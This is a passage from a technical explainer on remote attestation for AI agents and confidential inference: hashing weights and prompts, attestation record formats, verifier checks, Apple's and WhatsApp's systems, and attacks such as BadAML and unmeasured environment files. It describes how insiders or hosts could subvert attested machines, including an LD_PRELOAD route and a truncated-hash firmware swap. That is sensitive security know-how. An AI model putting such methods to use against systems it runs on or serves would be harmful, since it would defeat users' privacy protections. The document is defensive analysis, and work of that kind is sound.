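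Identical settings can also produce different hashes. Many agent configurations use JSON, a text format in which spacing and the order of named fields don't affect the meaning, so two programs can save the same settings as different bytes. Yang and colleagues avoid these false alarms by converting each pod's configuration to a standard form with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme before hashing it. This conversion doesn't change the contents of text strings. dstack's compose file stores the whole Docker configuration as one string, so an extra blank line in it would still change the hash.

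A separate hash for each component lets the verifier see which one changed, which it can't tell from a mismatch in E. The verifier can also apply different rules to each component, perhaps accepting several versions of the driver but only one prompt. However, a list of hashes is longer than E and discloses more, because someone who sees the hash of a short secret setting can guess possible values and hash each guess until one matches.

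A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, lies between the two. It hashes the components in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. With eight components, an agent can prove that its prompt belongs under the approved root by supplying the prompt and three hashes. A list of eight hashes would work almost as well, but with millions of entries the tree saves a lot of data.

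A system can also sign only the combined hash and send the list beside it, as measured boot does with its log.

### Measuring a terabyte of weights

The weights are usually far larger than everything else in the runtime. Suppose they occupy 1 TB and the machine can read and hash 2 GB per second. Hashing them takes 500 seconds, so the agent has to wait more than eight minutes before it can answer its first request.

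The assumed speed may be too high for a single hashing process. Bodea and colleagues report that attesting a model with SHA-384 took 15.6 seconds. If this was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from their main experiment, which occupied a little over 8 GB, the rate was roughly 0.5 GB per second. At that rate, 1 TB would take about 33 minutes. Hashing may have taken only part of the 15.6 seconds, and several processor cores could hash separate parts of a larger model at once if the storage were fast enough.

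A hash tree avoids a separate pass at startup. The publisher divides the weights into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) and computes a 32-byte hash of each. A block of the same size can hold 128 hashes, so each level of the tree is about 128 times smaller than the one below:

| Level | Number of 4 KiB blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 244,140,625 |
| Hashes, level 1 | 1,907,349 |
| Hashes, level 2 | 14,902 |
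| Hashes, level 3 | 117 |
| Hashes, level 4 | 1 |

The four levels of hashes take up about 7.9 GB, less than 1% of the size of the weights. At startup, the machine needs to record only the hash of the single block at the top. Whenever it reads a block of weights, it hashes the block and checks the result against the tree. It can keep verified hash blocks in memory, so most reads don't require going through all four levels again.

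Linux's dm-verity feature provides this kind of check for disks, and dstack uses it for its root filesystem. An operator could protect the disk that holds the weights in the same way. If the machine loaded every block, it would still hash the full terabyte, but it would hash each block as it loaded. If someone swapped the file after startup, the altered blocks would fail the check when the machine read them.

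The recorded root shows which weights the machine will accept from that disk. It doesn't show whether the machine has read them all, or whether the serving engine is using a different model from somewhere else. The measured configuration has to rule out the use of a different model.

### Omega measures only what is new

A long-running agent may handle thousands of requests with the same model and code, so hashing everything for each request would waste time. Omega, which Bodea and colleagues presented in December 2025, measures an agent's parts in layers and reuses earlier results:

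1. AMD's processor measures a small program called the trusted monitor, which contains a virtual TPM.
2. The virtual TPM records the firmware and the platform software that manages agents. The platform software then checks the graphics chip.
3. The user verifies this evidence once and sets up an encryption key for later requests.
4. When an application first runs, Omega hashes its code, its model, its policy and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise the model. It keeps these hashes in protected memory.
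5. For each request, Omega hashes the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines them with the stored hashes and the user's nonce in a new report.

Averaged over 100 runs, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. The input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Repeating all of this would take almost 26 seconds per action, but if the stored hashes are reused, mainly the 0.2 seconds remain. A stored hash reflects the model at the time Omega measured it.

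These numbers come from an incomplete prototype. Omega's design relies on AMD's privilege levels to keep agents away from the monitor and its measurements, but Bodea and colleagues ran their tests without that isolation and without trusted boot. They estimate from a separate test that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to the time an agent takes. Per turn, Omega was on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, but these figures exclude the time spent on measurements, so the full slowdown would be larger.

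Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches formal models of protocols for attacks. In the model, if a user accepts a report, the result came from a genuine Omega instance with the requested configuration. The proof assumes that the processor and graphics chip produce correct reports and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that stores its components.

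### What the proposed records include

Organisations that want to check one another's agents need a common format for the evidence. Several proposals build on the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), an internet standard for signed statements about a device or program. EAT has no built-in fields for AI models, so each proposal adds its own.

*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) focuses on what an agent can do. The record lists planning methods, tools and policy limits, such as a maximum temperature of 0.8. These are declarations rather than measurements, so an agent whose payment tool had been replaced could still truthfully list "payments" as a capability. The model field accepts either a hash or an identifier, and an identifier can stay the same when the weights change.

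*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) requires more information that a verifier can check. Its format includes hashes of the model's weights, its architecture and the policy on permitted inputs, plus a reference to a list of the agent's software. One token can contain others, so the owners of the hardware, the agent and the model can each sign their own part. Prompts and tools appear only as possible future additions, so a token for the accounts agent could identify the weights but omit the edited system prompt.

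A record can also describe a single answer. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes a receipt that combines hashes of the model, the request and the response with measurements of the platform. It has no separate fields for the system prompt or tool definitions. On TDX, the only registers it includes are MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1. If dstack produced such a receipt, its measurements would omit the root filesystem hash in RTMR2 and the compose hash in RTMR3. But the receipt also contains a hash of the full platform evidence, so a verifier who obtained that evidence separately could check the missing registers.

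The format offers three ways to hash a model's weights. One joins several files in filename order and hashes the result, so the hash doesn't record where one file ends and the next begins. Another avoids this ambiguity by hashing a list of the individual file hashes.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) has the most industry support. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi developed it, and OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August (Linux Foundation, 2026). The example in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) contains hashes of the weights, the policy and the agent's tool calls, along with a platform measurement and details of how the software was built. The tool-call hash can help an auditor confirm which calls the agent made, but not what code ran behind each tool. The example has no separate field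 for the system prompt, so the policy hash or platform measurement would have to cover it.

| Format | Status | Model | Prompt and tools | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability extensions (Huang) | Individual draft of June 2025, set to expire that December | Hash or identifier | Declared tools and limits | No specific measurements |
| EAT profile for agents (Messous and colleagues) | Individual draft of February 2026, set to expire in August | Hashes of weights and architecture | List of permitted APIs; no prompt or tool hashes | Nested tokens, tied to hardware where available |
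| Attested Inference Receipt (Tsyrulnikov) | Individual draft of March 2026, set to expire in September | Hash of weights | Hashes of the whole request and response | Selected registers and a hash of the full evidence |
| TRACE (PyPI) | Version 0.1, a developer preview | Hash of weights, name and version | Hashes of the policy and tool calls | One platform measurement in the example |

None of these is a finished standard. The three drafts are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone can make. TRACE's developers warn that later versions may be incompatible, and its governance is not fully settled. The Linux Foundation announced that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that official statements no longer mentioned the coalition.

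### When the model runs behind an outside API

Many agents don't run a model themselves. Suppose the accounts agent keeps its code, prompt and tools in a measured virtual machine, but sends each request to a model hosted by another company. The environment hash can cover the provider's address, the name of the requested model and the code that sends the request, but not the weights, chat template, serving engine or graphics chips the provider uses.

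The provider could replace any of these without changing the agent's hash. The faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 were on Anthropic's side of the connection, so a customer's agent could have received worse answers throughout those weeks even if nothing on the customer's machine had changed.

For models behind a cloud API, Messous and colleagues recommend including an identifier that the verifier can match against a statement from the provider. A match establishes which model the provider claims to offer, but not which one answered. TRACE's published example lists a weights hash for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are not public. An agent that calls Claude over the internet can't compute that hash and would have to get it from someone with access to the weights.

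A provider could sign each output with a key bound to a specific instance of a model, as Sharif proposes in another individual draft. The draft names silent substitution of weaker models as one of the threats. The signature shows which key the provider used, but the agent also needs attestation from the provider's machine to learn whether that key belongs to the approved model. If the agent's measured code checks this attestation before sending anything and stops when the check fails, a verifier can rely on the agent's hash to confirm that the check is in place.

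The hash has the same limit with remote tools. The accounts agent's hash may cover the payment tool's name, description and internet address, but not the server where the program that moves the money runs.

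## How does a verifier check the hash, and against what?

Suppose the accounts agent runs in a confidential virtual machine whose measurements cover its prompt, tools and weights. The clerk's company asks for evidence and receives signed data containing several hashes. The company has to decide whether to trust the signature, which values the hashes should have, and whether the evidence came from the machine that is about to receive the invoice.

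The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) provides a common vocabulary for this kind of check and defines the main roles. It is informational and doesn't prescribe a protocol.

| Role | Task | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The virtual machine that runs the agent |
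| Verifier | Judges the evidence against a policy and issues a result | A program at the company, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The company, which sends the invoice or withholds it |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | Intel or AMD |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that approved software should produce | The agent's developer |

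One organisation can fill several roles, which may defeat the purpose of the check. If the agent's operator also runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, the company relying on the check learns only that the operator approves of its own machine.

The verifier and the relying party apply separate policies. For example, a verifier might reject every machine with outdated firmware, while the company relying on it might accept a particular result for letting an agent read invoices but require a stricter one for letting it pay them.

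### Background checks and passports

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for evidence to reach a verifier. In the *background-check model*, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and gets a result back, as an employer checks a candidate's references. In the *passport model*, the attester sends its evidence directly to a verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to any relying party that trusts the verifier, as a traveller shows a passport at a border.

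Passports save work when many parties use the same machine, and relying parties don't have to handle each chip maker's evidence. But the result may be a little old by the time a relying party sees it.

The AI company Cohere uses both models in Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs language models in confidential virtual machines. The customer runs a program called a proxy, which checks the service and encrypts requests to it. Cohere's documentation page, *Remote Attestation*, explains that the method depends on the processor:

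- On AMD SEV-SNP, the proxy sends a nonce and examines the processor's evidence itself. This is a background check in which the verifier and the relying party share a machine.
- On Intel TDX, a service called Intel Trust Authority examines the evidence and issues a signed token, which is valid for only a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature on the token.

Customers on AMD machines still depend on one outside verifier, because NVIDIA's attestation service compares the graphics chip's measurements with NVIDIA's signed reference values. Customers on Intel machines trust Intel both as the maker of the processor and as the verifier. Intel can also provide quotes showing that every part of Trust Authority, its attestation service, that was involved in issuing a token ran unmodified code. These protect customers against a rogue operator, but they come from Intel's own hardware.

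An agent that calls an outside model could include a proxy like Cohere's in its measured software, as its built-in check on the provider.

### The checks, in order

For an AMD machine, the full procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, which the machine must include in the signed evidence. Otherwise the operator could replay evidence recorded before it altered the runtime.
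2. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the key that signed the evidence to AMD's root key, which it already holds. Without this step, anyone could write down the approved hashes and sign them with a key of their own.
3. It checks the patch level of the processor's security firmware. Researchers have extracted encryption keys from machines with older SEV-SNP firmware, so a verifier that ignored the patch level might trust a machine whose protection no longer works.
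4. It checks that debugging is off. Debug mode lets the host read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, so the operator could start the approved agent and then edit its prompt.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values. Without this comparison, the verifier would know only that a genuine processor was running some software, which could be an agent with a swapped payment tool.
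6. It checks that the evidence contains the public encryption key that the machine is offering. If it didn't, the operator could forward genuine evidence from an approved machine, attach a key of its own and read the invoice.
7. Only now does the company send the invoice or release a secret. If it sent the invoice earlier, a failed check would come too late to protect it.

A machine can satisfy steps 1 and 6 with one value. It puts *H*(*n*, *K*), a hash of the nonce *n* and the public key *K*, in the report data field. The verifier checks this value by hashing the nonce it sent and the key it received. An operator who substituted another key *K′* would need *H*(*n*, *K′*) to equal *H*(*n*, *K*), and such a key is infeasible to find with a good hash function.

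Shorter lists of checks are common. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists only the signature, the measurement and the nonce. An operator could pass all three checks by using a machine with vulnerable firmware or by forwarding another machine's response to the nonce.

Systems built for public use have also lacked necessary checks. In early 2025 the security company Trail of Bits audited Private Processing, the system Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the WhatsApp app didn't require fresh evidence and didn't check the reported patch level against AMD's certificate. It also reports that the servers running the language models didn't verify the evidence from their graphics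 chips. Meta fixed all three before launch.

### Where the expected value comes from

The comparison in step 5 is only as reliable as the list of approved values. A verifier can get that list from the software's vendor, a public log or its own build of the software.

A **signed list** is the simplest option. Cohere's proxy downloads its policies, which contain the expected measurements, from a GitHub repository called Integritee. It installs a policy only after checking a signature made with Sigstore, a system for signing software releases, so GitHub could withhold a policy but couldn't replace it with a false one. The signature shows that the vendor approved a value, but not that every customer received the same list, so a dishonest vendor could sign an extra value for a malicious version and send it to one victim.

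A **transparency log** makes a malicious version harder to hide. If verifiers accept only logged hashes, the vendor has to publish the hash of every version it wants them to accept. Cohere's policy signatures tie each release to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

Many logs are hash trees, so proving that an entry is present takes little data. In a log with a million entries, a proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Another kind of proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. Readers also have to compare the root hashes they receive, because a dishonest log keeper could otherwise show one tree to the public and another to a victim.

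To confirm that an entry is in the log, WhatsApp's app simply checks the signature on a statement from Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that keeps the log. The auditors noted that this depends on one central party being honest. Meta replied that an attacker would need the cooperation of two separate companies, and that future versions would let clients verify the log cryptographically.

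Logging a hash doesn't show that the software behind it is trustworthy. Someone still has to examine that software, and they need a copy of it because the hash doesn't reveal its contents.

The strongest option is for the verifier to do its **own build**, reading the source code, building the software and computing the measurements it should produce. This requires a reproducible build, and ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because compilers and packaging tools record the time, file paths or the order in which they processed files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) identifies three stages that must all be reproducible: compiling the program, packing it into a container and turning the container into the image that the processor measures. One party publishes its result, and the others repeat the build, compare their copies with the published one and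 then discard them.

If a build isn't reproducible, the report suggests using binary analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or using a program that a third party has already checked. Neither method is as conclusive as rebuilding the program from source and getting identical bytes.

A build from source would have exposed the poisoned agent-framework packages of November 2026, since the malicious code was missing from the main branch of Microsoft's repository. It wouldn't expose a backdoor in the source or in tools that every builder shares. If everyone builds with the same poisoned compiler, their hashes will match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that utilities for building Intel SGX enclaves, an earlier kind of TEE, arrived over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

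Cohere says its image, container policy and workload are open source and reproducible. A customer can therefore repeat the build and check the signed policy against the source. Customers who don't are relying on someone else to have done so.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and the user's device does this kind of check before sending one. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log of measurements of all the code running on the servers. The device receives a list of available servers and encrypts the request's key only for those whose attested measurements match a release in the log, so a server running anything else can't decrypt the request.

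The phone automatically checks only that the software appears in the log. Outside researchers have to examine what the software does. Apple publishes the compiled software for every production release, and the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* let researchers check the log's consistency, download a release, and run or modify it on a Mac. But Apple publishes source code for only some components, so researchers can't rebuild a whole release and compare hashes. They have to work out what the other components do from the compiled programs.

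Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. A release could therefore handle private requests for weeks before outsiders can inspect it. Because of the log, Apple can't later deny that it approved the release, which deters misconduct but doesn't prevent it.

The inspections do find problems. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* that a researcher earned $150,000 for finding a flaw, since fixed, that let an altered research server give the same attestation as a clean one.

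In the original design, Apple makes the processors, writes the software and runs the servers, although an outside observer monitors the checks on new hardware. A user who distrusts Apple therefore gains less from the hardware's signature than a Cohere customer gains from AMD's signature.

This partly changed in 2026, when Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the most sensitive software relies on at least two independent roots of trust, and that an append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in Apple's fleet. Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's, and Apple planned to publish an updated security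 guide later that year, according to InfoQ (2026).

### Why WhatsApp's images are hard to verify

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes Private Processing, which uses AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA graphics chips for message summaries and other features. Before the phone sends anything, it compares the server's measurements with an outside ledger. The phone checks only the first server it reaches, and that server's measured software then checks the servers that run the models.

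Meta planned to publish the images of these virtual machines, but nobody outside the company could rebuild them from source. The auditors rated this finding, TOB-WAPI-18, high severity. The images combined public Linux packages with programs that Meta had compiled itself, and changing a single instruction in one of those programs could be enough to create a backdoor. An engineer had compiled the boot firmware by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage.

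Hess and colleagues describe how a Meta engineer could exploit this. The boot firmware is supposed to compare the full 32-byte hash of each file it loads with an approved hash. During a legitimate update, when everyone expects the image's measurement to change, the engineer swaps in a version that compares only the first 4 bytes. Meta approves the new measurement and publishes it in the log. The firmware behaves normally in tests, so reviewers are unlikely to notice anything.

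The engineer then needs a malicious startup file whose hash begins with the same 4 bytes as the approved file's hash. Four bytes have 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a computer that tried a million variants per second would find a match in a little over an hour on average. Matching all 32 bytes would be infeasible. With the 4-byte match, the phone would receive a logged measurement from a genuine AMD processor and send its messages to a machine the engineer controls.

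The auditors accepted that malicious code might enter an image, as long as someone would probably discover it eventually. They concluded that in this case even Meta's own security engineers probably wouldn't discover it.

Meta has since automated its builds, recorded the versions of the open-source packages it uses and moved the main model server to vLLM, an open-source serving engine. This makes it harder for one employee to add an unrecorded change. The auditors still marked the finding as only partially resolved, because outsiders can't confirm what is in an image by reviewing the source. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, describes full reproducibility as a remaining challenge.

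### Keeping the list up to date

Agent software changes often, and every change to a measured component produces a new hash. If the accounts agent's developer edits the system prompt, verifiers need the new hash before the updated agent starts, or they will reject a legitimate machine. They also have to accept the old hash until every machine has been updated.

Hashing several components together makes the list of acceptable values grow quickly. Suppose a verifier accepts three versions of the firmware, four of the operating system and five of the prompt. A single hash over all three components can take 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 acceptable values. With a separate hash for each component, the verifier needs only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. Virtual machines of different sizes can add more values, since RTMR0 on Intel TDX covers the virtual hardware.

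Old hashes also have to expire. When researchers find a vulnerability in one version of an agent, the vendor can release a fix, but the vulnerable version keeps its valid hash and its place in the log, so an operator could deliberately go back to it. The WhatsApp auditors found that the app would accept log proofs of any age. Meta then gave the proofs for virtual machine images a lifetime of three weeks. A 24-hour lifetime, which the auditors had suggested as a long-term goal, would shorten the period in which an operator could use a vulnerable image but require Meta to renew every proof daily.

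A verifier can avoid maintaining a list by accepting any software that carries the developer's signature and a recent enough version number. This is convenient for an agent that changes every day, but anyone who steals the signing key or gets into the release process can approve an altered agent. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta require two engineers from independent teams to publish a new measurement, one responsible for the change and the other for confirming that the hash came from the automated build.

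### When the prompt or the code is secret

A company may have good reasons to keep its agent's prompt secret. The verifier can still check that the prompt hasn't changed by comparing its hash with an earlier one, but this doesn't reveal the prompt's contents. If the accounts agent's prompt has favoured one supplier since the company approved it, the hash will match every time.

Researchers can at least examine closed code if the vendor publishes the compiled programs, as Apple does. If the vendor publishes only hashes, outsiders can tell when the software changes but not whether any version is safe.

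One solution is to let a few trusted people inspect the secret content. Cloudflare's logs for WhatsApp include hashes of the language model's prompts, according to NCC Group's *Meta Whatsapp Message Summarization Service* (2025). Meta shows the prompts and weights only to outside reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. Users have to trust that these reviewers are competent and independent, and that the hash identifies exactly what the reviewers saw. The auditors also found that the hash didn't cover file names, so someone could rename the files to make the server use a different prompt from the one intended.

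To stop outsiders from guessing a short prompt from its hash, the developer can hash the prompt together with a long random number and give that number only to the reviewers.

Bicakci applies the idea to public research grants. A funding agency might use a language model to help score proposals but keep the scoring rules secret, because applicants would otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. Each evaluation in the proposed system produces a signed record with hashes of the submission, the model and the rules, along with the output. An auditor can confirm that the agency used the declared rules and didn't alter the score afterwards. This could settle a dispute over whether two applicants faced the same rules, but not whether the rules were fair. Bicakci writes that remote attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision."

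### Releasing keys only to approved runtimes

The relying party can use the result to decide whether the agent can work at all, as well as whether to send data. The model's owner encrypts the weights. A key service releases the decryption key only to a runtime that passes the checks, so an operator who alters the runtime can't decrypt the weights.

Companies that put their models on other people's computers want this for their own protection. Anthropic gives the security of model weights as one of its main reasons for researching confidential inference, along with the privacy of users' data. The method described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic has four steps:

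1. The key service holds the key that decrypts the weights.
2. The TEE opens an encrypted connection to the key service. The host relays the traffic but can't read it.
3. The TEE sends its signed evidence, which contains a new public key made for this exchange.
4. The key service checks the evidence, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Only the TEE holds the matching private key, so nobody else can use the reply.

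For large models, the service often holds a second key that encrypts the first. The encrypted key can then be kept with the weights in ordinary storage, and the TEE sends it to the service, which decrypts it.

Where the key service runs matters because whoever controls its policy controls access to the weights. A cloud provider's built-in service is the most convenient, but an intruder who took over the model owner's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights without any TEE. An owner that runs the service on its own machine avoids this danger but has to build the service securely and check the evidence correctly, which is difficult. The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the research organisation RAND effectively requires this for its two highest levels of weight security, but some TEEs lack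 the persistent storage that would make it easy.

They also recommend logging every use of the key. For especially dangerous models, the owner might keep the key service offline and connect it only when a server needs to load the weights.

The same method works for credentials. The company could store the accounts agent's payment credential with a key service that accepts only the approved hash. If the hash covered the payment tool, an agent with a swapped tool would fail the check and couldn't pay anyone. This protects the company even if the clerk's software never checks any evidence.

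A key service can't take back a credential it has released. If researchers find a vulnerability in the approved agent an hour later, the credential is already in the agent's memory, so short-lived credentials are safer than permanent ones. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar design and warns that it doesn't protect against vulnerabilities in the approved application or stop an operator from shutting the machine down.

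Key release also gives the user less assurance than it gives the key's owner. An altered runtime that can't decrypt the approved model could load a different one and use it to answer. To rule this out, the clerk's company has to check the evidence itself or rely on someone who does.

### What follows from a match

When every check passes, the verifier can draw a conclusion, but only under certain conditions. Suppose that:

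1. the hardware's signing keys are secret;
2. the measuring code is honest, meaning that it records what the machine actually loads;
3. the reference value is right, meaning that it belongs to the software the verifier intends to approve;
4. the measurements cover every relevant input; and
5. the evidence is fresh and bound to this connection.

Then the machine at the other end of this connection loaded the approved software.

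The hash looks the same whether or not these conditions hold, so the verifier needs separate reasons to believe each one. If each condition had a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 10%.

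## What can change while the hash stays the same?

The accounts agent's code might fetch its system prompt from a web address each time it starts. If someone edits the text at that address, the agent follows new instructions, but the code's hash stays the same because the code hasn't changed. The last section's conclusion holds only if the measurements cover every relevant input, and here they leave out the prompt.

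Let *C* stand for everything the machine measured, and *D* for everything the measured code later reads. The agent's behaviour *B* depends on both:

B = f(C, D)

A matching hash fixes *C* but leaves *D* open unless *C* checks *D*. Suppose the measured code accepts only inputs from a set *S* and stops if it receives anything else. A verifier who has examined *C* then knows that the behaviour is f(C, d) for some *d* in *S*. The hash also fixes the prompt if *S* contains only one, but if *S* contains every possible input, the code must be safe for all of them.

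An agent with only eight on/off settings has 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible configurations with the same hash. A company that tests one configuration and approves the hash also approves the other 255.

### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing found two inputs that could have let an attacker take over a machine without changing its hash. Hess and colleagues report that six consultants worked on the audit from 3 to 28 February 2025, spending two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. The consultants had the source code and access to running machines, and they assumed the attackers were Meta employees who could physically reach the servers. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware.

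They reported 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly:

| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Trail of Bits wrote in April 2026 that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the table lists two high-severity issues as still partly open. Outsiders can't rebuild the images, and the evidence doesn't fully establish that the processor belongs to Meta and that nobody has tampered with it. The six issues Meta fixed include the missing checks on freshness and patch levels, and both unmeasured inputs.

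### Settings that the machine read after the measurement

Finding TOB-WAPI-13 concerns a virtual disk that the host attached to each confidential virtual machine. The disk held settings, certificates and log proofs, and the machine's startup code copied certain files from it. One file set *environment variables*, named values that an operating system passes to a program when it starts.

Most environment variables hold ordinary settings, such as an address, but a few can change which code runs. On Linux, `LD_PRELOAD` names a library that a program loads before its usual ones, so anyone who controls that variable may be able to add code. Someone with access to the host could have used the settings file to run a program with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine and collect users' messages. The machines with graphics chips depended on the same file.

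The evidence would still have passed verification, because AMD's processor measures the virtual machine's initial memory, which doesn't include the attached disk. All the measured software was the approved version, and it worked as designed when it read the file and applied the variables. The phone would have received a genuine signature over a hash in the public log.

Meta's fix limits what the file can contain but still leaves the file unmeasured. The virtual machine now accepts only a fixed set of variable names. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. This rules out slashes, so a value can't give the path to a file in another directory. A list of permitted names is safer than a list of forbidden ones because Meta doesn't have to anticipate every dangerous variable. For the longer term, Hess and colleagues advised Meta to stop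 passing outside data through environment variables.

### Hardware descriptions that contain programs

On most servers, the operating system learns what hardware it is running on from tables that follow a standard called ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface). In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. Some contain small programs, written in a language called AML, that the kernel runs to set up devices. These programs can read and write memory.

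The WhatsApp machines accepted extra tables from the hypervisor without measuring them (finding TOB-WAPI-17). Memory encryption stops the hypervisor from writing to the virtual machine's private memory, but it didn't help here because the kernel can write to that memory and was running a program the hypervisor had supplied. The auditors confirmed the problem with a test table that wrote a recognisable number to a chosen memory address. A malicious table could have extracted messages or encryption keys.

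The evidence would have verified here too, because the tables arrive during startup and aren't part of the initial memory that the processor measures.

This time Meta's fix made the hash cover the input. Meta replaced the boot firmware with a version derived from Stage0, part of the open-source Project Oak. The launch measurement now includes the expected hash of the table, and the firmware compares the table it receives with that hash. AMD had recommended a virtual TPM, which would have recorded the tables as part of measured boot. Hess and colleagues also recommended that Meta publish the tables themselves, since the public log contains only their hashes.

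In NCC Group's separate review of the service, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) found another input under the host's control. The hypervisor could attach extra network interfaces to a virtual machine, and private data could have leaked through them. Meta also fixed this.

### BadAML

The problem with ACPI tables extends beyond WhatsApp. In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) used AML to run their own code inside both Linux and Windows confidential virtual machines without affecting attestation. The earlier attacks they discuss each depended on a particular processor or operating system, but BadAML does not, because it uses an industry-standard interface that operating systems and hypervisors widely support.

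Takekoshi and colleagues consider several defences. Turning ACPI off would break compatibility with existing systems. Closing the channel through which the hypervisor passes the tables would make virtual machines harder to configure. Measuring the tables would reveal any change, but someone would then have to decide which tables are safe, and the tables come from the cloud provider that the customer doesn't trust.

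A proposed sandbox lets AML access only the memory a virtual machine already shares with its host. This keeps AML away from the operating system's code and data, which are in encrypted memory, and legitimate AML programs need only the shared memory to control devices. The Linux version took 396 lines of code. In tests on 18 configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, covering both AMD and Intel processors, the sandbox stopped the attack and legitimate tables kept working. Each memory access by AML took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but these accesses are few and mostly happen during startup.

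The sandbox is part of the operating system, so the measurements can cover it. A verifier can then confirm that the sandbox is present without knowing which tables the host supplied.

Exposure to BadAML also depends on what the firmware measures. Contrast, a system from Edgeless Systems, runs each Kubernetes pod in its own confidential virtual machine. It was vulnerable on AMD SEV-SNP but not on Intel TDX, where the firmware records the ACPI tables in RTMR0, according to a March 2026 security advisory in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914 · Go · Github.Com/Edgelesssys/Contrast* (2026). *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) describes how Contrast's developers reproduced the attack on their own system and then blocked it with a sandbox. Meyer believes the attack applies to most products built on confidential virtual machines. Privasys' *[PATCH] ACPI* (2026) proposes adding a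 similar restriction to the Linux kernel.

### Build records that leave out inputs

A verifier's reference value can have a related weakness. Many developers build their software on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build instructions automatically. GitHub can issue an *artifact attestation* for the result, a signed statement that links the finished file's hash to the source code. According to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, the statement contains the build instructions, the repository, the organisation, the exact version of the source, the event that started the build and an "environment", which probably refers to a deployment target such as testing or production. None of the listed fields holds the values of environment variables used in the build.

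When the feature was in beta, Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* pointed out that the statement also omitted the inputs a person enters when starting a build and the variables stored in a project's settings. An attacker could use these to interfere with a build "without leaving a trace".

Suppose the accounts agent's build leaves out the payment filter whenever a certain variable is set. Building the same source with and without that variable then produces files with different hashes, and GitHub issues a valid attestation for each. Both attestations name the same source, and neither shows why the hashes differ. A company that approves every hash with an attestation for the right source would accept the agent without the filter.

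SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, requires build records to include any parameters that come from outside the build platform, and requires whoever uses the software to check them. However, SLSA requires a complete list only at Build Level 3, and GitHub's attestations by themselves reach Level 2. A user has asked GitHub to record the inputs that people enter. The example in GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification* lists the build's variables.

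On GitHub, developers can reduce the problem by writing the values into the build instructions, which are part of the recorded source, and ignoring values from elsewhere. A reproducible build would also expose the missing filter.

### Sorting an agent's inputs

Trail of Bits concludes that a TEE must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat that data as potentially hostile. For an agent, it helps to separate out inputs that may vary within limits set by the measured code:

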